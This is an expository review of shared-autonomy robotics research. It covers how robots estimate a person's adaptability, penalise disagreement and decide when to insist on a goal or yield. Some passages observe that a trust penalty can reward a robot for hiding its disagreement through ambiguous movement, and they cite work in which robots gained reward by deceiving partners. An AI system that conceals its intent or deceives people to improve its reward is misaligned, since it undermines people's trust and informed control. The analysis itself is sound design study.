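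The 2016 paper describes adaptability as a willingness to adapt that each person has before the task begins, and both the table and bottle models keep $\alpha$ fixed throughout the task. If adaptability is a stable trait, a robot could measure it once and reuse the estimate on another day or in another task. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran three online studies in 2017 that bear on whether it is stable, using participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

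One study used a new task in which a person and HERB approach each other in a hallway and have to pass on opposite sides. The researchers asked each of the 65 participants which side they preferred, then made the same side optimal for the robot to create a conflict. Participants clicked to move left or right until they were out of the robot's way. 48% switched sides, close to the share who had switched goals in the earlier table experiment.

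The robot's average estimate of adaptability was 0.85 for people who switched and 0.07 for those who did not. A wide gap was to be expected, because the robot based its estimates on the same choices that divided the participants into groups. The gap doesn't show that there are two distinct kinds of people, or that the same people would behave the same way next time.

In the repeated-trials study, 43 people carried the table four times. After the second trial, the researchers reset the robot's belief, so it again started by insisting on Goal A. They expected people who had at first refused to switch to be more willing now, because the robot had accommodated them and they would trust it more.

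Trust rose in this group (p < 0.001), but few of them switched. Among all participants, 47% followed the robot to its goal in the first half of the study and 53% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.518). Everyone who switched in the first half stayed with the robot's goal. Of those who did not switch in the first half, only 13% (about 3 of 23) switched in the second.

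The study also found that adaptability was related to attitudes that can change, so it may be a less stable trait than the previous result suggests. Before the task, participants rated how trustworthy HERB was and how confident they were of completing the task, each on a five-point scale. A logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome depend on several factors, found that participants who trusted HERB more were more likely to switch in the first half (β = 1.528, p = 0.010), while those who were more confident were less likely to (β = −1.610, p = 0.008). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 4.6 times the odds of switching, and each extra point of confidence with about one-fifth the odds. The two ratings accounted for roughly 36% of the variation and correctly classified 74% of participants.

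Confidence also rose among those who had not switched (p = 0.033). Nikolaidis and colleagues think the extra trust made no difference because these people had completed the task their own way and were sure they could do it again. If so, when the robot accommodated them, the added trust made them more willing to switch, but the added confidence made them less willing.

The transfer study tested whether adaptability carries over to a different task. Fifty-eight people carried the table twice and then met the robot in the hallway, again with its belief reset in between. In the hallway, 79% of those who had held out in the table task held out again, but only 50% of those who had switched did so again.

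Behaviour in the first task predicted behaviour in the second (β = 1.335, p = 0.028), and people who switched in the first had about 3.8 times the odds of switching in the second. But the effect was weak, accounting for only 12% of the variation, and the regression classified 62.5% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A robot that used its estimate of a person's adaptability from the table task in the hallway task would often be wrong, especially about people who had seemed flexible.

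### Learning that the robot gives way

The participants' explanations suggest why the two groups differed. Everyone who had held out in the table task had seen the robot change direction for them, and many expected it to do so again. One wrote that the robot had switched in the previous task "and I thought it would this time too". Another knew that HERB "would eventually figure it out and move in the opposite direction".

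People who had switched in the table task had never seen the robot give way, so they had less information about how it would behave. Among those who switched for the table but not in the hallway, 29% cited a social rule, which has little to do with a general willingness to adapt. They explained that people should walk on the right and that they were already on the correct side.

The hallway-only study offers a useful comparison, although Nikolaidis and colleagues don't make it. Its participants had not met the robot before, and 48% of them switched. People who had already switched in the table task did so in the hallway at about the same rate, 50%. If adaptability were mainly a stable trait, their rate should have been higher, because the table task would have filtered out the stubborn people. Among people who had seen the robot yield, only 21% switched.

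If about half of the 58 participants switched in the table task, as in the other table studies, then only about 35% of the whole group switched in the hallway. A stable trait would not explain this drop from 48%, but participants learning that the robot yields would. The studies are small, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. A better test would be to give some people a robot that never yields in the first task and see how they treat it in the second.

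If the participants' explanation is right, $\alpha$ combines two different things: how willing a person is to change, and how strongly they expect the robot to change first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a person's chance of switching is

$$w(1-y),$$

where $w$ is their willingness to switch if the robot won't, and $y$ is the probability they give to the robot yielding. Someone with $w = 0.2$ who thinks the robot will never yield has a 20% chance of switching. So does someone with $w = 0.8$ who is 75% sure that it will. A robot that tracks only $\alpha$ can't distinguish them, but it should treat them differently. If it kept insisting until the second person's expectation fell to 25%, their chance of switching would rise to 60%.

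A robot with a fixed-$\alpha$ model would do the opposite. Each refusal would lower its estimate of $\alpha$, and once it gave way, the person would be more confident that holding out works. The estimate could become self-fulfilling. The model also understates the drawbacks of yielding because it ignores the effect on the person's behaviour the next time. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but they leave this untested.

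### Models in which the person's response changes

Some recent work builds this kind of learning into the model. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) first measured how long a robot's influence lasts. Participants shared simulated roads with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down, for instance by merging in front of them. The car was programmed on the assumption that they would always respond to it in the same way. Each person encountered it 36 times, on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts.

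The 45 online participants chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. They passed the car significantly more often by the end (p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. Another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and they also made more progress along the road at the end than at the start. These drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving probably does not fully explain the change.

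Sagheb and colleagues conclude that a fixed model of the person fails over repeated encounters. They split the person's hidden state into a current strategy $z$ and a response rule $\phi$, which determines how the strategy changes. The rule can change too:

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t).$$

Here $s$ is the observable state, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model fits this scheme if $z$ is the person's mode and $\phi$ is their adaptability, which stays constant ($\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t$). In the newer model, the robot's current behaviour can change how the person responds later.

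In one simulation, drivers became more assertive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and more cautious again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, a car that planned for these changes had fewer collisions than one that assumed a fixed response, and it slowed the drivers down more. The test favoured the car that planned for changes, because its model already contained the two roles that the simulated drivers switched between. The approach also maintained its influence better than existing methods in studies with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a driving simulator.

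*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) more directly models the person's expectation that the robot will yield. The variable $\phi$ runs from 0, for a person who sees the robot as assertive, to 1, for a person who sees it as defensive. It changes slowly and affects the person's faster-changing strategy, which weighs making progress against avoiding a collision. A driver who expects the robot to yield gives more weight to progress.

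Thirty people drove a simulated car while a robot car tried to merge into their lane, 20 times with each of three controllers. One controller behaved transparently and accommodated the driver. Drivers took advantage of it, and their progress along the lane increased over the 20 encounters. The second stayed unpredictable so that drivers could not count on it to yield. The third behaved transparently unless too many merges had failed or the driver seemed to expect it to yield, when it became unpredictable. The second and third controllers both limited drivers' progress, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.811).

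People trusted the robot less and felt less comfortable with it when it kept them from learning that it yields, even if it did so only some of the time. On a seven-point scale, the median trust rating was 5 for the transparent controller, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. Median comfort ratings, in the same order, were 5, 2 and 4.

It is less clear whether a robot has to be unpredictable to avoid exploitation. Mun and colleagues simulated a predictable but assertive car, and the simulated drivers made as much progress against it as against the accommodating car. However, Mun and colleagues had programmed these drivers to become aggressive whenever they were sure what the car would do, whether or not they expected it to yield. A real driver who was sure a car would not yield might well let it in.

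Both driving studies also involve a sharper conflict than the one over the table, because the driver gains by keeping the lane and the robot gains by taking it. When a robot is there to help, experience can make people more willing to rely on it. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over repeated sessions. Their early behaviour did not always match their later preferences. Some grew more confident as they became familiar with the robot's movements and descriptions, while others stayed the same or became less confident in the third week. All of them eventually trusted it to handle social requests. A model of changing adaptability would need to allow it to rise or fall.

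## The penalty for disagreement in the robot's reward

An estimate of someone's adaptability affects the robot's choices only if the robot is penalized for disagreeing with that person. In the table task, the delay from a stalled table is enough of a penalty. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot a positive reward at each of the two goals and zero everywhere else. With a reward of 11 and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, each lost step reduces the reward's value by about 0.11.

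Nothing stalls in the bottle task, and the bottles are equally far away, so discounting shrinks both rewards by the same factor and the bottle with a reward of 11 always stays more valuable than the one with a reward of 10. A robot with only these rewards could still infer which bottle the person wants and how adaptable they are, but neither estimate would change its movements. The explicit disagreement penalty lets these estimates affect what the robot does, and Nikolaidis and colleagues note that removing it returns the robot to the fixed policy.

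The reward in the table task is also incomplete, because it counts only lost time and not how annoyed the person becomes. Lost trust is one of the reasons for yielding in both tasks, but only the bottle model includes a penalty for it.

### What each step costs

The robot's reward depends on whether the arm has arrived:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{goal}} & \text{if the arm is at a goal} \\ R_{\text{other}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

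On arrival, the robot receives the goal's own reward, whatever the two modes are. Before that, it receives

$$R_{\text{other}} = \sum_{m_R} R_m(m_H, m_R)\, P(m_R \mid \text{last } k \text{ steps}),$$

where $R_m$ is 0 if the robot's mode $m_R$ matches the person's mode $m_H$, and $C$ if it doesn't. $C$ is a negative number, and in the experiment it was −0.32. The probability is the perceived robot mode, so the robot pays in proportion to how likely the person is to think that it is heading for a different goal.

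Suppose the person wants the left bottle. If the robot makes a clear move to the right, one that only a robot bound for the right bottle would make, it receives a penalty of 0.32. A clear move to the left brings no penalty. A move straight ahead fits both bottles equally well, so the person gives each a probability of 0.5 and the penalty is 0.16. The robot receives this penalty even if it has already chosen the left bottle, because the person can't see that choice.

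The robot isn't certain which bottle the person wants, so it averages the cost over its belief. The table shows the expected cost of each move at three levels of belief.

| Robot's move | Belief in left bottle 0.5 | Belief 0.86 | Belief 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly right | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Forward | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Clearly left | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |

At a belief of 0.5, the penalty is the same for all three moves. After one push to the left, which raises the belief to 0.86 in the earlier example, the penalty for a clear move to the right is about six times the penalty for a clear move to the left.

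The reward on arrival does not depend on the person's mode. A robot that reaches the right bottle while the person is still pushing left earns the full 11, the same as if the person had switched to the robot's goal. Disagreement lowers the robot's reward along the way, but overruling the person at the end carries no extra penalty.

### Showing agreement and hiding disagreement

Because the penalty depends on what the person perceives, a robot that yields is penalized less if it shows its agreement early. Suppose the left bottle is one step ahead and one step to the left, so the arm can reach it in two steps by either route. If the arm goes forward and then left, the first move incurs a penalty of 0.16. If it goes left first, that move incurs no penalty, and the forward move that follows incurs less than 0.16 if a robot heading for the right bottle would be unlikely to move forward from there.

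If the person remembers more steps, the robot needs more than one move to show agreement. In the earlier example, a robot moves towards its own bottle with probability 0.6 and the other way with probability 0.1. With these probabilities, if the person remembers two steps and has just seen one move to the right and one to the left, the two moves cancel out. The robot then receives a penalty of 0.16 for the move with which it gives way. With $k = 1$, as in the bottle experiment, the penalty for the same move is only 0.05.

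The same formula penalises hidden disagreement less than open disagreement. Against a person with $\alpha = 0$, a robot that is determined to reach the right bottle loses 0.32 for every clear move to the right but only 0.16 for every forward move, so it does best to go straight ahead for as long as it can. With an adaptable person, the benefit of openness makes up for the larger penalty. A clear move to the right is penalised twice as much as a forward move, but it also makes the person twice as likely to switch. Once they have switched, clear moves to the right carry no penalty, while forward moves still lose 0.16. The penalty is meant to protect trust, so it is awkward that it favours open disagreement with adaptable people and ambiguity with stubborn ones.

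*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) describes earlier research on trust in which a robot could get more reward by deceiving its human partner. The proposed remedy was to add a trust term to the robot's reward. A trust term that counts only visible disagreement would not reliably prevent deception.

The robot could also show its goal without changing its path. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used an assistive arm that gave visual or auditory feedback about the goal it had inferred. With this feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the person's intended goal more often, and people made fewer corrections. Showing the robot's belief over all the goals did not consistently help further. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, the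 arm conveys its intent through touch by changing how it responds to the person's input, which also improved agreement in user studies.

The 2017 formula uses only the robot's movement to estimate which mode the person thinks it is in, so it would too heavily penalize a robot that also displays its goal. If a light on the left bottle convinced the person that the robot was going there, the robot should receive no penalty for moving forward.

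### Disagreement about a movement

Even when the person and the robot have the same bottle as their goal, they can move differently. The person may push forward while the arm turns left, and this carries no penalty if the person still identifies the robot's mode correctly. Nikolaidis and colleagues regard such clashes as unnecessary and remove them with a separate rule. The robot copies the person's input when it is confident enough that they share a mode. Otherwise it takes the action its plan prescribes.

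This rule leaves the choice of path to the person once the goal is settled. It would probably have suited some participants in Javdani et al.'s grasping study, who pushed against the robot's help because they wanted to reach the object their own way. But the robot also copies the person's mistakes. If the person's hand slips to the right, the arm moves right, even if the robot remains confident that the left bottle is their shared goal. In open space, the person can correct this with another push.

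Nikolaidis and colleagues left a penalty for disagreement between actions to future work, though they expected it to produce similar behaviour. One way to measure such disagreement comes from *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. It is the angle between the user's command and the command that the arm carries out:

$$\theta_d = \operatorname{arctan2}\big(|a_{\text{out}} \times a_H|,\; a_{\text{out}} \cdot a_H\big).$$

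The table compares this angle with the goal penalty for a person who wants the left bottle, assuming that every sideways move is clear.

| Person's push | Robot's move | Goal penalty | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 0.32 | 180° |
| Left | Forward | 0.16 | 90° |
| Forward | Left | 0 | 90° |
| Left | Left | 0 | 0° |

The two measures agree except in the third row, where the robot turns towards the person's bottle sooner than the person does. A penalty on the angle would discourage this movement, but the goal penalty rewards it. The measures also differ when the person lets go of the joystick. The person then gives no command to compare with the robot's, but the robot still has a belief about the person's goal and can still disagree with that goal.

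In the study, 24 people grasped objects with a robot arm that blended their commands with its own. When the average angle was larger, people tended to rate their feeling of control lower. The researchers varied the weight given to the robot's command, which affects both the angle and how much the robot does, so the correlation doesn't prove that people minded the angle itself. Still, a designer can compute the angle at every step and compare it with these users' ratings.

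Many systems are now trained with a penalty for deviating from the person's commands. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a class of "copilots", assistants trained to balance the task's reward against deviation from the human pilot's input. Such a copilot doesn't need a list of goals. But if the penalty depends only on how far its command departs from the pilot's, a small correction to the grip and the first step towards another bottle can incur the same penalty.

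### A substitute for lost trust

In the bottle model, the penalty $C$ lowers the robot's reward during the task to account for the risk that people who lose trust in the robot will later stop using it. Nikolaidis and colleagues set its value by hand. They measured trust by asking participants, after three trials, how far they agreed with two statements, including "The robot was trustworthy". Participants gave these ratings only at the end, so the ratings could not measure how much trust they lost at each step of disagreement.

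The penalty $C$, set at −0.32, matters only relative to the gap between the two goal rewards, because doubling the penalty and both rewards would leave the robot's behavior unchanged. That gap is one point, so three steps of open disagreement, with a total penalty of 0.96, cancel nearly all of the better bottle's advantage. The experiment did not test whether participants would accept this tradeoff.

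The total penalty also depends on the length of the time steps the designers choose. If an arm openly disagrees with the person for two seconds, the penalty totals 1.28 with half-second steps but 2.56 with quarter-second steps for the same movement, unless the designers halve $C$.

The model penalizes disagreement at the same rate for every person and every choice. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that how burdensome an action is for a person depends on their physical capability and how much they enjoy doing it, and that existing work models only some of the burdens involved. People probably also mind being overruled more when they care about the outcome. The participant in the feeding study who wanted a particular marshmallow had a reason to care about the choice, while someone who picks one of two bottles at a researcher's request has hardly any. The model would penalize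 the robot equally for disagreeing with either person.

Trust is also unlikely to fall by the same amount at every step. Guo and colleagues cite studies which found that trust has a negativity bias, meaning that bad experiences affect it more than good ones, and that it stabilises over time. Their model adds up good experiences in a number $s$ and bad ones in a number $f$, with an average trust of

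$$\frac{s}{s+f}.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a success adds 1 to $s$ and a failure adds 2 to $f$. A person with $s = 4$ and $f = 1$ has an average trust of 0.80. Three failures in a row lower it to 0.57, 0.44 and 0.36, so the first failure lowers trust almost three times as much as the third. A person with ten times as much experience of the robot, $s = 40$ and $f = 10$, also starts at 0.80, but one failure lowers their trust only to 0.77. If people experience disagreement as a failure, a robot should be most careful about disagreeing with new users and about its first disagreement with any user.

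Mahmud and colleagues assume the opposite pattern. In their model of carrying an object past obstacles, discomfort $g$ grows at each step by the probability that the robot's route is not the one the person wants. Stubbornness then rises exponentially:

$$\phi = \phi_0\, e^{g/\eta},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the person's initial stubbornness and a larger $\eta$ means a more tolerant person. Suppose that $\phi_0 = 0.5$, $\eta = 10$ and the probability of a mismatch is 0.8 throughout. The first step of disagreement raises stubbornness by 0.04 and the ninth by 0.08, which takes it past 1, the point at which the robot starts to follow. With $\eta = 20$, this takes 18 steps.

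One model describes trust, which may drop most after the first unpleasant surprise, and the other describes patience, which runs out gradually and then quickly. Both could happen in the same person. A flat penalty fits neither pattern, but there is little evidence about which pattern would fit the bottle task better.

### The case for a single number

The flat penalty uses only quantities that the model already tracks, so the robot doesn't need a way to sense trust. The designers have one number to adjust, and standard software can compute the whole policy before the robot works with anyone. The resulting policy also worked in the human experiment, where the robot often led people to the better bottle and they still rated their trust in it highly.

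Other models treat trust as a hidden variable, which takes more computation than a penalty does. The planning software could easily handle the increase, since adding five levels of trust to the bottle task would raise the number of states from 520 to 2,600. Finding out how trust changes from one step to the next is harder, and a model that relied on made-up changes might be no better than a made-up penalty.

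The researchers tested only one non-zero value of $C$ with human participants, so the experiment's success is also limited evidence for that particular value. The result supports having some penalty for disagreement, but a penalty twice as large, or one that fell with each step, might have worked as well or better.

### Learning the cost from people

People's own choices could provide a better value for the penalty. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), participants worked with a robot on a chemical task and chose between pairs of settings for its speed and its distance from them. The researchers then trained a model to predict these preferences from behaviour alone, so that a robot could eventually adjust itself without asking.

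The same method could estimate $C$. Suppose a person compares two runs, one that ends at the right bottle after three steps of open disagreement and one that ends at the left bottle with none. If the person finds them equally good, then $11 + 3C = 10$, ignoring discounting, and $C$ is about −0.33. If a single step of disagreement makes the runs equal, $C$ is −1. This works only if the person accepts the robot's rating of the bottles. It also measures which run the person prefers, which is not quite the same as whether they trust the robot.

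Mahmud and colleagues come closer to fitting the penalty for disagreement to data. They treat $\eta$, the person's tolerance, as something to identify from human feedback. They ran a study with 20 people to inform their model, but they still assume the exponential form.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, replace a fixed blending weight with one that a neural network learns by trial and error. Unlike a flat penalty, the learned weight makes the amount of intervention depend on the situation. They also prove that the robot's share of control should fall as its uncertainty about the goal grows and rise as obstacles become more restrictive, though the second result follows closely from their assumption that help is worth more in tight spaces. But they trained the network on simulated human inputs, so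 it could learn how much to help but not how real people feel about being overridden.

Mun and colleagues define the cost of lost trust in a way that conflicts with the 2017 penalty. In their merging task, $\phi$ is the driver's belief that the robot car will yield, and $H$ measures how uncertain that belief is, from 0 to 1. The trust cost is

$$0.9\,H^2 + 0.1\,(1-\phi)^2.$$

The penalty is 0 when the driver is certain that the car will yield, only 0.1 when the driver is certain that it will insist, and 0.925 when the driver has no idea which it will do. Predictable insistence therefore adds almost no penalty, whereas in the bottle model it has the largest penalty of anything a robot can do. Mun and colleagues also set their weights by hand, but the trust ratings in their driving study support the general direction of those weights, since trust was lowest for the controller that ignored this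 penalty. That controller was both less predictable and less accommodating, so the ratings don't show which of the two mattered more.

### Limits instead of prices

A designer can also limit how much the robot may give up for the sake of trust. Guo and colleagues do this by rewarding changes in trust instead of charging for each step. If $\Phi(s)$ is the value placed on the person's trust in state $s$, the robot receives an extra reward of

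$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole task, the intermediate terms cancel and only the trust at the start and at the end counts. A robot that upsets someone and then wins back their trust ends up with nothing to pay, while under the flat penalty five steps of open disagreement cost 1.6 whatever happens later.

Because of the cancellation, the robot also can't give up more task reward than the difference between the highest and lowest values of $\Phi$, ignoring discounting. If $\Phi$ ranged from 0 to 0.5, the robot would never yield in the bottle task, because yielding would reduce its task reward by a full point. Guo and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated search-and-rescue mission.

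*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes "trust satisficing", in which the robot aims for as much trust as the situation requires and monitors it through indirect measures during the task. On this view, a robot could disagree freely while trust is ample but would have to be careful when trust is close to the minimum, whereas a flat penalty discourages disagreement equally in both cases.

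Other researchers put the limit on the task. The controller in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) changes the user's input as little as possible while keeping strictly within safety limits. When 66 people tried it in a simulated environment, performance, trust and perceived control improved.

A safety limit suits only one of the two bottle examples. If the left bottle is too heavy for the arm, a load limit rules it out, and that should not change however hard the person pushes. If the left bottle is worth 10 instead of 11, it breaks no limit, so the robot would follow the person every time. A penalty is more useful here because it lets the robot try for a modest improvement and give up if the person resists.

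*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applies a limit to a joint-action task in which a person and a robot arm take turns placing blocks on a grid of nine cells. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements with at least four cells filled and no two filled cells side by side. The person wants to fill a diagonal, but the robot doesn't know this. The robot looks for an arrangement that satisfies its own task and fits what the person is doing, because if it stuck to one that left the diagonal incomplete, the two could undo each other's work forever. It asks the person to change something, for example by removing the block in the middle, only if their moves keep blocking every such arrangement.

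The robot will then always complete its task, as long as the person eventually does what it asks. This method does not penalize steps of disagreement, but the designers can adjust how readily the robot makes a request. They still have to decide how much delay is as bad as one interruption, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing $C$.

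## When the robot insists and when it yields, and how the parameters decide

In the models of Nikolaidis and his co-authors, the robot takes the action with the highest expected total reward at every step, given its belief about the person, whether or not that action opposes them. It has no separate rule for insisting or yielding, so the penalty for disagreement affects its behaviour only through this calculation. Small changes to the numbers in the calculation can turn a robot that gives way to stubborn people into one that never gives way to anyone.

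### The complete planning problem

The bottle task and the table task are both mixed-observability problems, but they differ in what the robot has to infer and in what it loses by disagreeing.

| Part of the model | Bottle task | Table task |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot observes | The arm's position and the robot's last move | The table's angle and both partners' modes over the last three steps |
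| What the robot infers | The person's mode and adaptability | The person's adaptability |
| Robot's actions | Left, right or forward | Clockwise or counterclockwise |
| Whose actions change the world | Only the robot's | Both partners' |
| Reward before arrival | A penalty of up to 0.32 per step | 0 |
| Number of states | 520 | 3,670 |

Each step of the bottle task runs in the same order. The robot moves the arm, the person sees the movement and may switch goals, and the person then pushes the joystick. After the push $a_H$, the robot updates its joint belief over the adaptability $\alpha$ and the person's current mode $m'$:

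$$b'(\alpha, m') \propto P(a_H \mid m') \sum_{m} P(m' \mid m, \alpha, a_R)\, b(\alpha, m).$$

The sum gives the probability that a person with adaptability $\alpha$ follows mode $m'$ after seeing the robot's move $a_R$. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how well the push fits the mode.

The belief has to be joint because two separate ones would lose track of which adaptability goes with which goal.

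Solving the problem exactly is infeasible because a belief can take infinitely many values. Nikolaidis and colleagues used a solver called SARSOP, which computes good actions for a sample of the beliefs that the robot could reach from its starting belief. SARSOP runs before the task begins, so during the task the robot only has to look up the best action for its current belief, act, and update the belief.

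This approach is harder to compute with richer models of the person. Sagheb and colleagues, whose model lets a person's way of responding change, solve it exactly only in small problems and otherwise use approximations. In their driving study, Mun and colleagues avoid the full calculation with a planner that compares 100 candidate sequences of actions over the next five steps, using one average estimate of the driver's state. It takes about 0.11 seconds to decide. But planning from one average forecast leaves out what the robot would learn from the driver's reaction, and such learning is a large part of the bottle robot's reason to disagree.

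### Two simulated people

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the bottle policy with two simulated users who both first steered towards the left bottle. The user with $\alpha = 0$ kept steering left, and the robot complied. The user with $\alpha = 0.75$ switched, and the robot went to the right bottle.

The table below retraces these two runs with the push probabilities from the earlier examples (0.6 towards the person's own bottle, 0.3 forward and 0.1 the other way), so its numbers are illustrative. Before the first step, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to each bottle and equal weight to each of the five levels of adaptability.

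| Person | Step | Robot's move | Person's push | Belief in left bottle | Mean estimate of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | Forward | Left | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| α = 0 | 2 | Right | Left | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| α = 0 | 3 | Right | Left | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| α = 0 | 4 | Left | Left | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| α = 0.75 | 2 | Right | Right | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| α = 0.75 | 3 | Right | Right | 0.04 | 0.65 |

At step 1 the robot doesn't know which bottle the person wants, so it moves forward, which is useful for reaching either one. The person's push to the left reveals which bottle they want but not how adaptable they are, because the robot has not yet favoured a bottle.

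At step 2 the robot moves right, against the person's apparent wish. The stubborn person pushes left again. The adaptable person has a 64% chance of switching after this move, and does so in this run. The robot's estimates of adaptability immediately diverge, to 0.37 for the stubborn person and 0.63 for the adaptable one.

At step 3 the robot moves right in both runs. The stubborn person refuses a second time, which lowers the robot's estimate of their adaptability to 0.26, and the robot turns left at step 4. The adaptable person pushes right a second time, but this hardly changes the estimate of their adaptability because they and the robot already agree by then. The second push mainly confirms that the first was not a slip.

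The robot follows the same policy with both people and doesn't sort them into types beforehand. It behaves differently with each person only because they push it differently.

The table task shows the same pattern. In simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot needed two steps to work out that a person with $\alpha = 0$ would not switch, and then turned the table the way that person preferred. A person with $\alpha = 1$ switched after one step. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the robot took several steps to estimate $\alpha$ well, and also reached the better goal.

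### Why the robot opens by disagreeing

In the table experiments, the robot always began by turning towards the optimal goal, even though it had no information about its partner. The robot's estimate of its partner's adaptability does not change when the two agree, so a robot that followed from the start would learn nothing about how adaptable its partner was.

Other robots look for information without opposing anyone. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a robot that guides a pedestrian whose destination it doesn't know. The robot heads for junctions where the pedestrian's choice of street will help show where they are going, while staying on a route that suits the most likely destination. This method can help the robot learn where the person is going, but not whether they would accept a different destination. To learn that, the robot has to propose one.

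The block-placing robot of Gitelson and colleagues, by contrast, starts by adapting. It accepts any arrangement that meets its requirements, so it gains nothing by persuading someone who is already heading towards such an arrangement.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) uses a parameter more like $\alpha$. The person acts as either a leader or a follower, and the robot keeps a belief about which. The person watches the robot's motion for a while, updates their belief about the robot's role, and then may change roles with some probability. The robot accounts for this when it predicts what the person will do, so its prediction depends on the motion it is planning. If the robot doesn't know the person's real probabilities of changing roles, it has to plan with estimates.

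The robot does not have to test its partner at the start of the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues consider a longer task in which the pair first move a table out of a room and then carry it through a narrow corridor. If disagreement reduces the reward less in one of these stages, the robot may disagree there to learn about its partner, even if the partner is already doing the right thing. This would score well under the table task's reward function, but the partner might object to being opposed for no visible reason.

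### A simplified rule for the bottles

The published policy comes from a solver, so it is hard to see why the robot insists or yields when it does. A simplified version of the bottle task makes this easier to see, though it is an illustration and not part of the published analysis. Suppose the robot knows $\alpha$, later rewards are not discounted, every move the robot makes is unmistakable, and yielding carries no penalty. The person initially wants the left bottle, and the right bottle is $n$ steps away.

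If the robot insists, the first step is certain to be a disagreement. The second is a disagreement only if the person has not switched, which has probability $1-\alpha$, and the third has probability $(1-\alpha)^2$. Adding these up gives the expected number of disagreements:

$$D_n = 1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1} = \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha},$$

or simply $n$ if $\alpha = 0$. Each disagreement costs 0.32, and the right bottle is worth $11 - 10 = 1$ more than the left. The robot should therefore insist if

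$$0.32\, D_n < 1,$$

which means that it can afford about 3.1 disagreements. On a very long path, $D_n$ is close to $1/\alpha$, and the rule becomes $\alpha > 0.32$. On a shorter path the robot can insist with more stubborn people, because it reaches the bottle before the penalties have added up.

| Steps to the right bottle | Adaptability above which the robot insists |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Insists with everyone |
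| 4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| Very many | 0.32 |

With three steps left, the robot can lose at most $3 \times 0.32 = 0.96$, even if the person has $\alpha = 0$. This is slightly less than the difference in value between the bottles, so the robot goes to the bottle on the right while the person is still pushing left.

Nikolaidis and colleagues averaged the reward over 1,000 simulated runs and found, as expected, that the robot reached the optimal goal more often with more adaptable users. But users with $\alpha = 0$, who never switched goals, also earned a higher average reward than the suboptimal bottle alone would have given them. Some of them had happened to push forward in the first few steps, which fits either bottle. By the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was already close to the optimal bottle, so it continued there.

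A stubborn person's outcome therefore depends partly on how soon they make their wish clear. With the push probabilities used above, someone who wants the left bottle has a 9% chance of starting with two forward pushes. Someone who does this cares about the left bottle just as much as someone who pushes left immediately, but is less likely to get it.

### When the robot does not know the person

Now suppose that the path is long and that the robot starts with equal weight on the five levels of adaptability. Its mean estimate is 0.5, so one unmistakable move to the right has an even chance of winning the extra point. The move costs 0.32 either way. A first test of the person is therefore worth

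$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.32 = 0.18.$$

If the person refuses and the robot can read the refusal without error, its estimate falls to 0.25. A second test would be worth

$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.32 = -0.07,$$

and every later refusal would make another test less attractive still. The robot should disagree once and then give way.

The robot gains 0.18 only because it can stop insisting. If it had to commit in advance to insisting all the way, it would lose 0.32 at every step of a long path with the fifth of people who have $\alpha = 0$. Yielding to everyone would gain nothing. The robot does better by testing each person once and acting on the response than by either of these.

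Noisy inputs make the robot more persistent because it gives less weight to each refusal. In the run traced above, the first refusal lowered the estimate only to 0.37, because a push to the left could have been a slip. At that estimate a second clear move was still worth about $0.37 - 0.32 = 0.05$, so the robot moved right again and gave way only after the stubborn person refused a second time.

Short paths have a similar effect. After one unmistakable refusal with four steps left, the robot expects about 2.9 more disagreements if it insists to the end. The expected penalty is 0.94, low enough that the robot keeps insisting. With five steps left, the penalty rises to 1.10 and the robot yields. Counting the first test as a step, the robot therefore never yields on a path of five steps or fewer. If it had known from the start that the person's adaptability was zero, it would have yielded on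 a path of four or five steps. The robot's uncertainty about whether people are stubborn thus makes it yield less often to some who are.

### When disagreement stalls the table

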